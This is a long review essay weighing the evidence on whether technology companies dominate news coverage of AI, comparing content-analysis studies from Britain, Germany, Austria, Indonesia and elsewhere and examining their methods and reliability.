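# Do Technology Companies Dominate News Coverage of AI? The Evidence and the Dispute

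## What industry dominance means and how it is measured

News outlets wrote little about artificial intelligence (AI) before the early 2010s, but coverage has grown sharply since. Most readers lack the expertise to judge what they read, so communication researchers have long asked who shapes the coverage. A common answer is the companies that build and sell AI.

Much of the support for the claim that industry dominates AI coverage goes back to *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018), which examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. It found that 33% of sources came from industry. A follow-up from the Reuters Institute, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, reported that academics made up around 17%. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) coded two years of articles from American,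 British, German and Swiss newspapers and found a much smaller gap. Company people voiced 13.4% of the interpretations of AI in those articles, scientists 11.5%, and journalists nearly two thirds.

Both results could be right. The two teams counted different things, and "dominance" is a loose enough word to cover either.

### Four claims under one word

The claim that industry dominates AI news may mean that companies supply the story pegs, the events that give reporters an occasion to write, such as a product launch, a new study or a court ruling. It may also mean that reporters quote company people more than anyone else, that stories mostly treat AI as a business matter, or that the tone flatters what companies sell. People who make the general claim tend to switch between these meanings. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* begins with pegs (nearly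 60% of the British articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements), moves on to sources, and then cites a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive evaluations and economic framing. That is reasonable in a survey of the literature, but evidence for one of the four claims is not evidence for the rest, because each can be true while the other three are false.

Industry can dominate a story by one measure and not by another. If a company unveils a face-recognition camera and a reporter asks two law professors and a civil-liberties campaigner whether the police should have it, the company prompted the story but had no other part in it. If a judge rules that a developer copied novels unlawfully and the reporter quotes the chief executive, the company's lawyer and one novelist, most of the sources speak for the company, but a court prompted the story, which is critical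 and about legal responsibility. A central bank's forecast of job losses, debated by economists and union officials, makes a gloomy business story with no company in it. A hospital team's delight with its own tumour-spotting software makes a glowing story about medical progress, which is good for the reputation of AI and so for the firms that sell it, though no firm launched a product or spoke to the reporter.

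The measures also diverge in real data, much as they do in these invented cases. In the articles that Zai and colleagues coded, people from companies were the largest group of outside voices by a narrow margin, but only 13.1% of interpretations were economic, while 35.5% concerned progress. Scientists and journalists also leaned towards favourable views of AI, so a newspaper could be enthusiastic about AI without quoting any executives.

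### Agenda setting, framing, standing and tone

Communication researchers have older concepts for these different kinds of influence.

Agenda setting is influence over which subjects people think about, rather than what they think of them. The founding study, McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), drew on interviews with 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw asked each voter what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were talking about, and sorted the political news that reached the town into 15 categories. The voters' ranking of the main issues matched the emphasis in the news almost exactly, with a correlation of +0.967 (1 would be a perfect match). The study built on the work of the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press is "stunningly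 successful in telling its readers what to think about", whether or not it changes their opinions.

This is why news pegs matter. If product launches prompt most stories about AI, readers may come to think of AI as a series of products, even if every story is hostile. However, McCombs and Shaw wrote that their correlation did not prove an effect, and that news emphasis reflected, to a considerable degree, what the candidates chose to talk about. The candidates may therefore have set the press's agenda before the press set anyone else's, and companies may do the same.

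In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Entman's best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it, but only 22% did when the same option was described as 400 people dying.

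Agenda setting and framing have since grown closer. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field shifted from studying the prominence of issues to studying the prominence of particular attributes of an issue, which is close to what Entman meant by salience.

Standing means having a voice in the news. Ferree, Gamson and colleagues (2002), in *Standing*, borrowed the word from law, where it means the right to bring a challenge in court. A group has standing when reporters quote its interpretation, directly or indirectly, but not when they only describe or criticise the group. If a story about warehouse robots quotes the operations manager and reports that 300 packers will lose their jobs, only the manager has standing.

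Tone, the simplest of the four, is whether a story presents AI as mainly beneficial, mainly harmful or neither. People often confuse it with framing. A story with an economic frame can contain a forecast of new wealth or of mass redundancy, so Zai and colleagues recorded the angle and the position (for, against, neutral) separately. Tone towards AI can also differ from tone towards companies, since a reporter can admire the technology but distrust the firm that sells it.

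### How researchers turn articles into percentages

Nearly all the evidence comes from content analysis, which means sorting a sample of texts into defined categories and counting the results. The study by Zai and colleagues is a useful example because they describe every stage, and choices at each stage affect the final percentages.

The sample includes one quality newspaper and one tabloid per country: the *Wall Street Journal* and *New York Post*, the *Guardian* and the *Sun*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *BILD*, *Tages Anzeiger* and *Blick*. The only American quality newspaper is therefore a business daily, which could easily raise the share of company voices. The articles run from November 2020 to 17 November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the sample misses the boom in coverage that followed.

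The team then searched a news database for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents. They left out the abbreviations "AI" and "KI" because these returned too many irrelevant results, such as authors' initials. The search therefore missed any article that used only the short form. It returned 2,594 articles.

The team discarded the many articles that did not interpret the technology, such as event listings and articles that only mention that a company works in AI, and kept 1,588. This rule is sensible for studying interpretations, but it excludes some articles that would matter for measuring how often companies appear in the news.

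Coders followed a codebook, a set of written rules for what to record. It listed six frames (sweeping hope or doom, progress, scientific uncertainty, economic consequences, ethics, public accountability), and coders marked each one they found, along with its position and whoever voiced it. If nobody in the story offered an interpretation, the journalist counted as the speaker. This rule explains why journalists hold such a large share, which would not appear if only quoted people were counted.

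Eleven coders then trained on the rules and applied them in three trials. The team adjusted the codebook after the first trial and used the third, which covered 110 articles, to test whether the coders agreed with one another.

Raw agreement is a poor test, because coders can agree by luck. Two people who sort articles into two categories by tossing coins will match half the time. An agreement coefficient removes the luck and rescales what is left:

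coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With two equally common categories, a score of 0.7 means that the coders agreed on 85% of articles, and 0.8 means 90%.

*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) measures agreement on a task much like coding tone. Five coders read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated how each portrayed the challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Krippendorff's alpha, which is calculated from disagreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.76. Hayes and Krippendorff call that modest. By resampling the judgments 10,000 times, they estimated a chance of about 1% that the true figure was below 0.70 and about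 95% that it was below 0.80. The data would therefore be usable for a researcher who accepts 0.7 but not for one who requires 0.8. The 0.76 also depends on treating small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Most disagreements were one step apart on the scale, and counting every mismatch equally would have lowered the score to 0.48.

Zai and colleagues report intercoder agreement of 0.70 for the choice of frame and 0.72 for the type of speaker, and consider both satisfactory. They use one of a family of coefficients that calculate chance agreement from the number of available categories. With eight types of speaker, chance agreement is one in eight, so a score of 0.72 would mean that two coders chose the same type about three times in four. Hayes and Krippendorff object to these coefficients because rarely used categories raise the score, and several of the speaker types were very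 rare. Journalists accounted for 62.6% of the total. Two coders guessing in the proportions found would agree about 43% of the time, and using that figure for chance agreement would lower the score to about 0.57.

That estimate is rough, and it assumes that the test articles had the same mix of speakers as the rest. Zai and colleagues chose their coefficient because they think it handles unbalanced categories better, and Krippendorff is recommending his own. Still, coders may have disagreed about the speaker a quarter of the time, so the data are weak evidence for a gap of two percentage points between companies and scientists.

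The last step is counting, where the main danger is losing track of what the percentage is a percentage of. *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), the Oxford Martin School's press release for the British research, misreported a third of the sources as a third of the articles. If every article quotes one executive and two other people, companies account for a third of the sources but appear in every article.

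Zai and colleagues also analysed the same newspapers with software, to compare the results with their hand count. One program picked out named people and organisations that appeared as the subject of a sentence. Another grouped words into topics and estimated whether the language around them was positive or negative. Politicians' share rose from 3.2% of the interpretations in the hand count to 32.8% in the automated count, the largest of any group, while journalists' share fell from 62.6% to 14.6%. The program could not distinguish people who speak from people the reporter merely mentions, and reporters seldom name themselves in their own articles. Within the progress frame, the human coders found mostly favourable positions, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. Zai and colleagues attribute this to the software's inability to account for context. This explanation seems right,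 and it is a reason to check how any large automated study identified who was speaking.

### What a count leaves open

Even if the count is accurate and companies do supply a third of all sources, the figure alone can't tell us why reporters chose them. According to Ferree and colleagues, journalists usually say they quote people who are, or speak for, serious players with enough power to affect what happens, regardless of personal sympathy. That could account for the companies' share. Reporters short of time could also be taking quotations from press releases, a form of what researchers call an information subsidy, or companies could be making most of the things worth reporting on that beat. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to talk to reporters or compare their stories with the material they received.

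Omissions are even harder to measure, since coders can only mark what is on the page. Entman's example is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War. News reports presented a vigorous dispute between two remedies, war now or sanctions with war probably later, but hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A coder who tallied statements for each remedy might well have recorded a balanced debate. Similarly, an even split between praise and criticism in coverage of a new AI product could hide the absence of anyone who thinks the product should not exist. Entman also objected that coders who simply add up positive and negative remarks treat them all as equally noticeable, when a reader may remember the headline and forget the ninth paragraph.

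Entman argues that salience depends on the audience as much as on the text. Readers may remember a single obscure mention if it suits what they already believe, and miss a heavily repeated point that doesn't fit their beliefs. So a frame that coders find in an article may or may not have influenced anybody. McCombs and Shaw could write about voters because they interviewed 100 of them. Zai and colleagues interviewed no readers, so their percentages cannot show whether two years of AI stories made *Guardian* subscribers any warmer towards the companies in them.

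## The case that companies lead the coverage

Researchers who hold that companies lead AI coverage usually have in mind articles in which a reporter writes up a firm's product announcement, the firm's executives explain what the product will do, and few people from outside the firm are quoted. They worry that newspapers publish so many of these articles that readers come to see AI as something companies make and customers buy, rather than something a parliament might debate. Brennen and Nielsen made this case for Britain in 2018, and researchers in Germany, Indonesia and elsewhere have since made versions of it for their own countries.

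### The British study

Brennen and Nielsen worked with Philip Howard of the Oxford Internet Institute. Of their six outlets, the *Telegraph* and *MailOnline* lean right, and the *Guardian* and *HuffPost* lean left. The other two were the BBC and the UK edition of *Wired*. According to the institute's press release, the industry products, announcements and initiatives behind nearly 60% of the articles ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. The outlets also regularly covered promotional events, start-ups, buyouts and conferences.

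Industry supplied 33% of sources, most of them chief executives or other senior managers. Government supplied only a sixth as many, or 5% to 6% of the total. Still, two-thirds of sources came from outside industry, so Brennen and Nielsen are accurate when they write that a "plurality" came from industry. The press release's word "dominated" describes what prompted the stories better than it describes the sources in them.

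The 33% figure could understate how much space executives got. It is a share of unique sources, and if that means each person counts once no matter how many articles quote them, famous executives count no more than obscure ones. Elon Musk alone came up in 12% of the articles.

The 60% figure, however, depends on which articles count as being about AI. A story about a running shoe whose maker advertises the AI inside it is almost by definition a product story, and a sample limited to articles mainly about AI would exclude it.

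The six outlets differed in what else they covered. Those on the right gave more attention to economics and geopolitics, and those on the left to ethics, including discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. Brennen and Nielsen treat this as a sign that AI was becoming a party-political subject. The attention to discrimination also limits their main claim, because no company trying to steer the coverage would choose that theme.

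For people who hold this position, though, the most important finding is probably that the articles often presented AI as a competent answer to public problems, from cancer and renewable energy to coffee delivery, and that reporters and commentators rarely asked whether it was the best answer. If that is right, companies have more influence than a count of their quotations suggests, because the articles are built on the premise of their sales pitch. But this finding has no percentage attached. It rests on the researchers' reading, and "often" and "rarely" are hard for anyone else to check.

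Brennen put little blame on reporters, explaining that news organisations were cutting specialist posts, including those of science and technology reporters, just as AI became a large subject.

### A technology that can solve nearly anything

The same team examined premises in a later paper, *What to expect when you're expecting robots*. The paper is a critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how texts build up assumptions, and it draws on the sociology of expectations, which studies the effects that predictions themselves have. If investors and ministers believe that driverless lorries are five years away, they will direct money and road policy accordingly. The lorries then become more likely, or investors lose a lot of money. So it matters who gets to make predictions in the news.

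According to the paper, outlets shape expectations through their choice of sources and their use of comparisons. The choice of sources matters because a manufacturer and a road-safety researcher will give different dates for the arrival of driverless lorries, and readers will take the published date as the likely one. Comparisons are subtler, because a reporter who likens AI to electricity suggests that it will be as far-reaching without making any claim about what it can do.

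According to the paper, this creates the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", which it defines as "a collective of technologies capable of solving nearly any problem". Artificial general intelligence usually means a single system with the full range of human abilities, and nothing in the news of 2018 came close to that. But a reader who saw a tumour detector and a translation app both called "AI" could easily take them for one very capable system. Years later, David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University, made the same complaint to the BBC, saying that the media "think of it as a single entity".

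A single system such as ChatGPT can now handle many different tasks, so the expectation was less fanciful than "pseudo" implies. The paper's objection still holds for the coverage it examined, because those articles credited a collection of narrow products with a generality none of them had.

### Germany and the Netherlands

The largest test outside Britain is *Wie Deutschland über Algorithmen schreibt* ("How Germany writes about algorithms"), a study by Fischer and Puschmann (2021) for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. They used a topic model, a program that looks for groups of words that tend to appear together, on about 18,000 texts published from January 2005 to June 2020 in national newspapers, magazines and technology websites. They named each group after looking at its typical words and sample articles, then kept the 18 topics that were about AI or algorithms. Business topics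 took up 42.5% of the coverage, social and political topics 31.5% and technical topics 26%.

Google and Facebook each had their own topic within the business group, and both topics were among the largest of all. Fischer and Puschmann's search terms included the German words for "algorithm", so a column attacking how Facebook ranks posts would probably have added to the business total. The 42.5% is therefore good evidence that companies were a leading subject of the coverage, though it doesn't show much about whether that coverage was favorable.

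The study also covers a long enough period to trace change, which most of this research can't do. Between 2005 and 2008, science was very prominent, with stories about algorithms in physics or medical research projects. Business topics then overtook it, and the share of social and political topics fell sharply. This is equally consistent with companies moving into the coverage as the technology became profitable and with there being more commercial AI to write about by 2018 than in 2005.

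Three coders read a random sample of 300 articles, half from the mainstream press and half from technology sites, to answer questions that a topic model can't. An earlier trial had given an agreement score of 0.824, above the stricter of the two usual thresholds. Reporters mentioned and quoted business people and companies more than any other group. They also quoted scientists often, but hardly ever politicians or civil-society groups. The theme was opportunities in 42% of the articles and risks in 12%.

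Fischer and Puschmann suspect that reporters writing about new products quote scientists mainly to make the products sound credible. If so, many of the scientists in the German sample were supporting the company's story and should not count as balance. Fischer and Puschmann acknowledge that this is a guess, and the coding did not test it.

Of the 300 German articles, 60 were about digital infrastructure and 54 about everyday assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Health care was the subject of 26, education of four and climate protection of two. The articles thus focused much more on technology that people buy or use at a screen than on uses that schools and hospitals decide on and taxpayers fund.

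A year later, Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022), in *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, addressed the running-shoe problem. They pointed out that a topic model's results depend heavily on what goes into it, so they included only articles with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening paragraph. They also added regional newspapers, which earlier research had mostly ignored. In the resulting 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021, the economic perspective, which included trade fairs, company news and smart products, was still the largest in national, regional and specialist media alike.

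This is some of the best evidence for the position, since the pattern survived a stricter sample and a different mix of outlets. But the same study shows that companies don't prompt all the coverage. Attention rose when the German government published its AI strategy at the end of 2018 and peaked in the following quarter. It fell by around half with the arrival of Covid-19 and recovered in 2021, at the time of the European Union's AI Act. During the pandemic slump, the economic perspective became more important again. Business news may be the AI coverage that remains when political attention shifts elsewhere.

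Evidence from the Netherlands supports the case less clearly. *Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Press* (Vergeer, 2020) examined all Dutch newspapers from 2000 to 2018 and found a wide range of topics, including a steady interest in football-playing robots. Technology giants had become more prominent in recent articles, but so had fake news. Kieslich and colleagues cite the paper among the studies in which an economic view of AI gains ground, partly through business spokespeople. But its main results concern topics and sentiment, and positive and negative sentiment stayed in balance throughout, which contradicts the claim that coverage flatters AI.

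### Indonesia

The highest company share comes from Indonesia. Tuasikal's *Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged* (2024) examined 777 articles that five large news sites published between January and June 2024, and sorted their sources into categories adapted from the British study. Of the 1,025 sources, 570 spoke for business (55.6%), 168 for governments or international bodies (16.4%) and 134 for universities or research (13%). Members of the public accounted for 110, and advocacy groups for 43.

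The AI industry was also the most common topic. Its products, deals, investments and executives were the subject of 58.9% of the articles, compared with 23.5% for effects on society and work and 16.2% for misuse and regulation. The industry figure is close to the British one of nearly 60%, though the two studies defined their categories differently and the match may be partly luck.

Tuasikal found that 60% of the articles had only one source, usually from a business. This finding best captures what the critics mean by dominance, because companies could supply a third of all sources and still appear mostly in stories that also quote other people. Some stories with two or three sources also quoted only people from companies.

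Liputan6.com published 40% of the articles and drew 67.1% of its sources from business, which raises the average. The business share was 48.9% on Detik.com and Kompas.com. Business and government tied at 38% on Tempo.co, and government came slightly ahead on tvOneNews.com, but those two sites together published only 53 articles.

Outside experts, however, were scarcer in ordinary news reports than the totals suggest. Kompas.com had the most academics, 56, but they appeared in opinion pieces, not in news reports. One law professor wrote 11 of the site's 18 opinion pieces. Most of the advocacy voices on Detik.com also came from opinion pieces, and members of a single organisation, ICT Watch, wrote five of that site's 11.

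Tuasikal's title refers to a suspicion about where the business quotations came from. Only nine of the articles were labeled as paid, but two competing sites ran articles with different headlines and an identical sentence about a bank's use of Microsoft technology in its chatbot. Tuasikal concludes that outlets were printing company announcements as news without being paid. A shared quotation is strong evidence of a shared press release or press conference, but one example can't establish how common the practice was.

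The study has other limits. Tuasikal reports no test of agreement between coders, and counted people whom an article "quoted or referred to", which is broader than giving them standing. The only interview was with an ICT Watch member who writes for Detik.com, so the study lacks explanations from the reporters who chose so many business sources. Tuasikal also did not code for tone. None of these limits is likely to account for a gap of 570 to 134.

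### How far the pattern travels

Tuasikal also cites figures for American newspapers of 64.7% for business sources, 29.1% for scientists and 23.6% for experts from outside science. These add up to more than 100%, so they are presumably shares of articles in which each group appeared, and they should not be compared directly with the Indonesian 55.6%. The ratio of business sources to scientists is a safer comparison. It was a little over two to one in the American papers and just under two to one in the British study.

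According to Tuasikal's summary, Sun and colleagues' 2020 newspaper study found that business, government and researchers shaped the news, while ordinary citizens and critics were almost absent. Benefits appeared more often than risks. This suggests a slightly different kind of dominance, in which the main divide is between institutions, including companies, and everyone else.

The pattern was different in two national American newspapers. Opgenhaffen, a media researcher at KU Leuven, analysed *New York Times* and *Washington Post* articles on AI and automation from 1985 to 2020, and found that work, art and education were the most prominent topics. The coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic over the period, without treating AI mainly as a business story.

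Evidence from Portuguese-speaking countries is closer to the British pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that product coverage dominated, especially in two specialist technology outlets. It attributes this to hurried reporters who rely on public-relations material and to a lack of expert writers. *Apocalypse or Redemption*, Canavilhas and Essenfelder's study of five Portuguese national newspapers, found that coverage was plentiful but superficial and that reporters frequently reused sources from other texts. Reuse would help any group that already leads the coverage, because a quotation from a chief executive can keep circulating long after the press conference.

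Research on news coverage since ChatGPT mostly measures topics rather than sources. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) identifies four main topics in worldwide coverage of generative AI: business, companies' development of the technology, regulation and security, and education. The first two are about companies. Within the business topic, one cluster of words concerned revenues, shares and financial statements, and another reflected optimism about efficiency at work.

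The BBC is a useful check because it has a public mandate and carries no advertising in the UK. *Media Representations of AI* (Leotescu, 2026) covers about 60 of its online articles from December 2023 and January 2024. The main theme was research and development in 23 articles, particular uses of AI tools in eight, regulation in six and jobs in five. The BBC filed 17 of the articles under technology and 15 under business. Leotescu found that the benefits of AI in health care were a prevalent theme, but the headlines quoted as examples were about a cancer tool from scientists at Warwick and a lung-cancer scanner at Ipswich Hospital, not about companies.

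### The argument about hype

In his 2024 essay, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, used these findings to criticise journalism. He argues that industry sources lead the coverage and that reporters often take claims about what the technology can do, or might do one day, "at face value". In his view, the coverage then feeds the hype cycle, in which expectations rise and later collapse. He ends by largely agreeing with Timnit Gebru, the founder of an independent AI research institute, who had written that news organisations hype AI in every boom without checking their own archives for what they printed decades earlier.

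People in the AI industry complain to Nielsen about relentlessly negative stories about killer robots, and he grants that such stories exist. He also cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented that some newsrooms favor alarming stories about extinction. But he argues that these are the conspicuous cases, and that surveys of the coverage as a whole find it mostly positive and industry-led.

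The main support for this is the review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors, which found mostly positive evaluations and economic framing. The positive tone is probably the most widely replicated finding in this research. A report that Nielsen also cites reached a similar conclusion about the Canadian press.

The review has two weaknesses as evidence that companies lead the news everywhere. As Nielsen describes it, its conclusions concern tone and framing, not who was speaking. The vast majority of studies also look only at American or British news, and their methods are not always comparable, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). Thirty studies centred on the same two countries are weaker evidence than thirty independent tests would be.

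National politics also shapes the coverage. Nielsen cites a comparison by Weili Wang and co-authors of British, Chinese and Indian reporting from 2011 to 2022, which found that debates about AI tend to follow each country's priorities, hopes and fears. A government that treats AI as a national project may produce enthusiastic coverage with little help from companies.

The weakest part of Nielsen's argument is the claim that reporters take what companies say "at face value". Showing that would require checking which claims in a set of articles came true, and how many of the false ones a competent reporter could have caught. The studies he cites show only that companies spoke often and critics seldom, which makes credulity likely but does not prove it. Most of them also predate the boom in generative AI, as he points out. Early work on British headlines from the boom describes them as alternating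 between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that coverage is only flattering.

### Why it might matter to politics

Critics of company-led coverage think it matters more for AI than for cars, where companies also lead the news, because AI raises questions that only public bodies can settle and business coverage crowds them out. Brennen said that the coverage "positions AI mostly as a private commercial concern" and so undercuts the role of public action. Product news covers what a system costs and whether it works, but seldom whether the police should be allowed to buy it or who pays when it makes a mistake.

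Kieslich and colleagues argue that how seriously policymakers take the risks of AI depends largely on public pressure, and that this pressure depends on media coverage because most people have little direct contact with the technology. They doubt that Germany can get the "human-oriented" AI its government promises unless the media pay more attention to social and ethical questions.

Tuasikal also draws on the idea of "primary definers", which the cultural theorist Stuart Hall and colleagues wrote about in 1978. Primary definers are the people who first say what a problem is, so that everyone who speaks later has to respond on their terms. For example, if a company introduces facial recognition as a way to shorten queues, critics end up arguing about queues, and if the company is an article's only source, the article leaves out their arguments altogether.

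The best evidence that the coverage neglects public action is in the German study. A third of the texts that Fischer and Puschmann's coders read contained a specific recommendation. Most of these called for better skills among users and the public, and far fewer called for oversight, control or regulation. Fischer and Puschmann warn that this leaves individuals with the burden of using AI responsibly. They also note that politicians remained rare in the articles while the German parliament was giving much more attention to algorithms. This counts against the explanation that politicians were missing from the news because they had nothing to say.

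### Missing comparisons

None of these researchers says how often reporters should quote companies. The British study compares industry with academia and government, but not AI with other subjects. If business people make up a third of the sources in stories about medicines or mobile phones, then a third is normal for reporting on anything that companies sell, and the complaint should be about technology journalism in general. If the usual figure is 15%, AI is a special case. Counting sources in two or three related subjects, with the same codebook and newspapers, would settle this with fairly little work.

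The counts also give every appearance equal weight. A chief executive who introduces a chatbot and one who defends it after a lawsuit each add one to the industry total, although the second appears because somebody challenged the company. Coders could record whether anyone in the article disputes the company's claims. Tuasikal's figure for single-source stories comes closest to this, since those stories include no other source who could contradict the first, though the reporter still may.

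The largest gap in the evidence is change over time. The British figure of 33% is from 2018 and the Indonesian figure of 55.6% is from 2024, so the difference could reflect the arrival of ChatGPT, the working conditions of Indonesian reporters or the choice of news sites. Separating these explanations would require repeating the 2018 count on the same six British outlets.

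## The case that the dominance is overstated

Some researchers have tested the claim of industry dominance. Zai and colleagues predicted that people from companies would do most of the commenting on AI, and that scientists and politicians would do less. Brantner and Saurwein (2021), in *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, predicted that companies would be the most visible group in Austrian debates about who is responsible for the problems of automation. Both predictions drew on the British research, and neither was confirmed.

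Companies were still prominent in both studies, and their people were the largest group of outside voices. But scientists followed so closely that "dominance" seems like the wrong word.

### A narrow lead over scientists

In the hand count, company people spoke four times as often as politicians, as Zai and colleagues had predicted. The other part of their prediction failed, with scientists less than two percentage points behind the companies. Experts from outside science, including campaigners for human and digital rights, voiced 6.3% of the interpretations. Citizens, interest groups, judges and soldiers together voiced about 3%. In the automated count, scientists were slightly ahead of companies, by 20.8% to 18.6%, but that count also included people whom reporters only mentioned.

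All these shares look small because journalists account for 62.6% of the interpretations. Without the journalists, company people account for about 36% of the remaining interpretations and scientists for about 31%. In the British study, industry made up 33% of sources and academics around 17%. The companies' share is therefore roughly the same in both studies, even though one counted interpretations and the other counted people. The main difference is that scientists' share was almost twice as large in the later study.

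Zai and colleagues attribute the journalists' large share to the kind of debate AI prompts. An election or a parliamentary bill gives parties a timetable and a reason to speak, and reporters follow the parties. AI news has had no such timetable, so reporters respond to events as they happen and have more say over how to interpret them.

That explanation is plausible, but the 62.6% still doesn't measure independence. Under the coding rules, a reporter who copied a hopeful sentence from a company's announcement without attribution would have counted as the speaker. Zai and colleagues also did not record what prompted each article, so their results don't address the strongest part of the British case, which concerns story pegs.

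### What each group said about AI

The hand coding also weakens the claim that newspapers treat AI mainly as a business matter. The second most common frame, after progress, was scientific and technical uncertainty, at 16%. It covers articles about what researchers still don't understand and the limits and flaws of existing systems. Economic consequences ranked third among the frames for which the paper gives hand-coded figures, and ethics was the least common of the six.

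Each group mostly talked about what it knew. Politicians and people from companies tended to appear in coverage of economic consequences, and politicians also in coverage of public accountability. Scientists appeared in coverage of uncertainty, but also of sweeping hope or doom. Zai and colleagues give the example of decoding protein structures, which a scientist may call a breakthrough while warning that the AI tools for it are not yet reliable. Journalists, judges and soldiers appeared in coverage of ethics and progress.

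Most groups spoke in favour of AI more often than against it. Politicians and company people were proportionately the most euphoric, and both tended to be optimistic about the economy. Journalists were largely favourable when they wrote about progress, and scientists also leaned in favour. The main exception was civil society, in which Zai and colleagues put citizens, interest groups and non-scientific experts. Its members were more apocalyptic than euphoric in their sweeping predictions. They were also the most critical about economic consequences, though their favourable statements slightly outnumbered their unfavourable ones. Judges and soldiers were more critical, but they spoke too rarely for the figures to mean much.

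This makes the frequent quoting of scientists less reassuring. If scientists and executives mostly agree that AI is a good thing, quoting more scientists does little to change the views readers encounter.

Zai and colleagues suspect that most of the scientists were computer scientists, but they did not record disciplines. They recommend that reporters speak to more philosophers, social scientists and lawyers, and seek out more critical voices within science and business.

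### Who answers for automation's problems

Brantner and Saurwein studied arguments about blame. They searched an archive of Austrian newspapers, magazines and broadcast news for mentions of robots, AI, algorithms or automation, and found 45,034 articles published from 1991 to 2018. They drew a random sample of 1,500, and a graduate assistant coded the 1,176 that did more than mention the subject in passing. Brantner checked the coding on a further 60 articles. Agreement was 0.85 or higher on every variable, well above the figures Zai and colleagues report for their hand coding.

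The study found 296 responsibility claims in 161 articles, meaning statements that someone caused a problem or should solve or prevent it. People from companies made 96 of the claims (32.4%), scientists and educators 91 (30.7%), journalists 63 (21.3%), civil-society groups 26 and politicians 16.

Companies were more prominent as targets of claims than as speakers. Industry was the target of 132 claims (44.6%), compared with 69 for politics and 43 for society in general. Scientists spoke often but were seldom told to do anything, while the reverse was true of politicians.

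Company speakers made half of the claims about industry. They directed 66 of their 96 claims at their own field, and in 37 of these they assigned responsibility to themselves. Scientists directed only 13 of their 91 claims at science. Without the company speakers, 200 claims remain, 66 about industry and 54 about politics. Outsiders still held companies responsible more often than they did any other group, but by a much smaller margin.

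Critics of company influence and their opponents could both use this result. A manufacturer that promises in the newspaper to retrain workers is taking responsibility for the effects of its machines, as critics want, but it is also presenting the problem as one companies can handle, which leaves less reason for a law. Some of the claims may not have been about harm in the usual sense. Brantner and Saurwein's list of risks includes the failure of industry and economic policy to adapt, so an executive who urged Austrian factories to automate faster could have counted as assigning responsibility to industry.

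The near-tie between companies and scientists also comes from an unusual part of the coverage. Only 13.7% of the articles contained a responsibility claim, and those articles were more negative than the rest. Most stories about a new robot or gadget would have contributed no claims. Scientists should do well in articles about risk and blame, yet companies matched them there.

Only 15.1% of the articles in Brantner and Saurwein's study concerned AI, while 56.6% concerned robots. They found responsibility claims in 18.1% of the AI articles, or about 32 articles over 28 years. Their result is good evidence about news coverage of automation in Austria, the only country they studied, but weak evidence about coverage of AI.

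They also describe research by Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after it began posting hateful messages. International news coverage blamed Twitter users more than twice as often as it blamed Microsoft and, according to the researchers, adopted the company's reasoning. Coverage can therefore favor a company even if reporters don't quote it more than anyone else, and a count of speakers would miss that.

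The Austrian articles are similar in tone to those that Zai and colleagues coded. Around 44% were positive or fairly positive about the technology and 17% negative or fairly negative, with the rest neutral or balanced. Still, 48% of the articles on AI and 61% of those on algorithms mentioned at least one risk. The share of all articles that mentioned a risk rose with the volume of coverage and stayed around half from 2015.

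### Germany after ChatGPT

The most serious limit of both studies is their age. The Austrian articles end in 2018, and Zai and colleagues acknowledge that they missed the boom in coverage caused by generative AI. They also don't report results for each country, although they expected companies to have more standing in the United States, Britain and Switzerland than in Germany, where political parties are stronger. A near-tie in the combined figures could hide a clear lead for companies in one country and for scientists in another.

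Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026), in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence*, analysed articles about ChatGPT and similar tools in ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. Scientists and entrepreneurs were the two largest groups of speakers and appeared almost equally often. Lüders and colleagues argue that little systematic research supported the accusation of economic bias. Most studies of AI news describe its themes and tone, and the few that look at speakers record features such as employer, gender or nationality, but not what the speakers know about AI.

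They therefore also sorted speakers by expertise. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT*, an earlier version of the paper by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, explains the categories. Performative experts can build AI applications but may be unable to explain how the technology works. Epistemic experts study the technology and can explain how it works and where it fails. Others, such as ethicists or specialist writers, neither build nor study the systems but know enough to judge them.

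The coverage was not balanced by this measure. Practical expertise in developing AI, usually tied to business, was more common than scientific knowledge of how the technology works or professional assessment of its effects. Lüders and colleagues conclude that the coverage lacked independent evaluations of what the tools can do.

This is the best evidence for parity since ChatGPT, but also a good reason not to make too much of it. Counting sources by employer treats a professor who helps build a product as balancing the firm that sells it, when both may be invested sources, people with a stake in the product. Fischer and Puschmann had suspected something similar in German coverage, where scientists seemed to lend credibility to new products.

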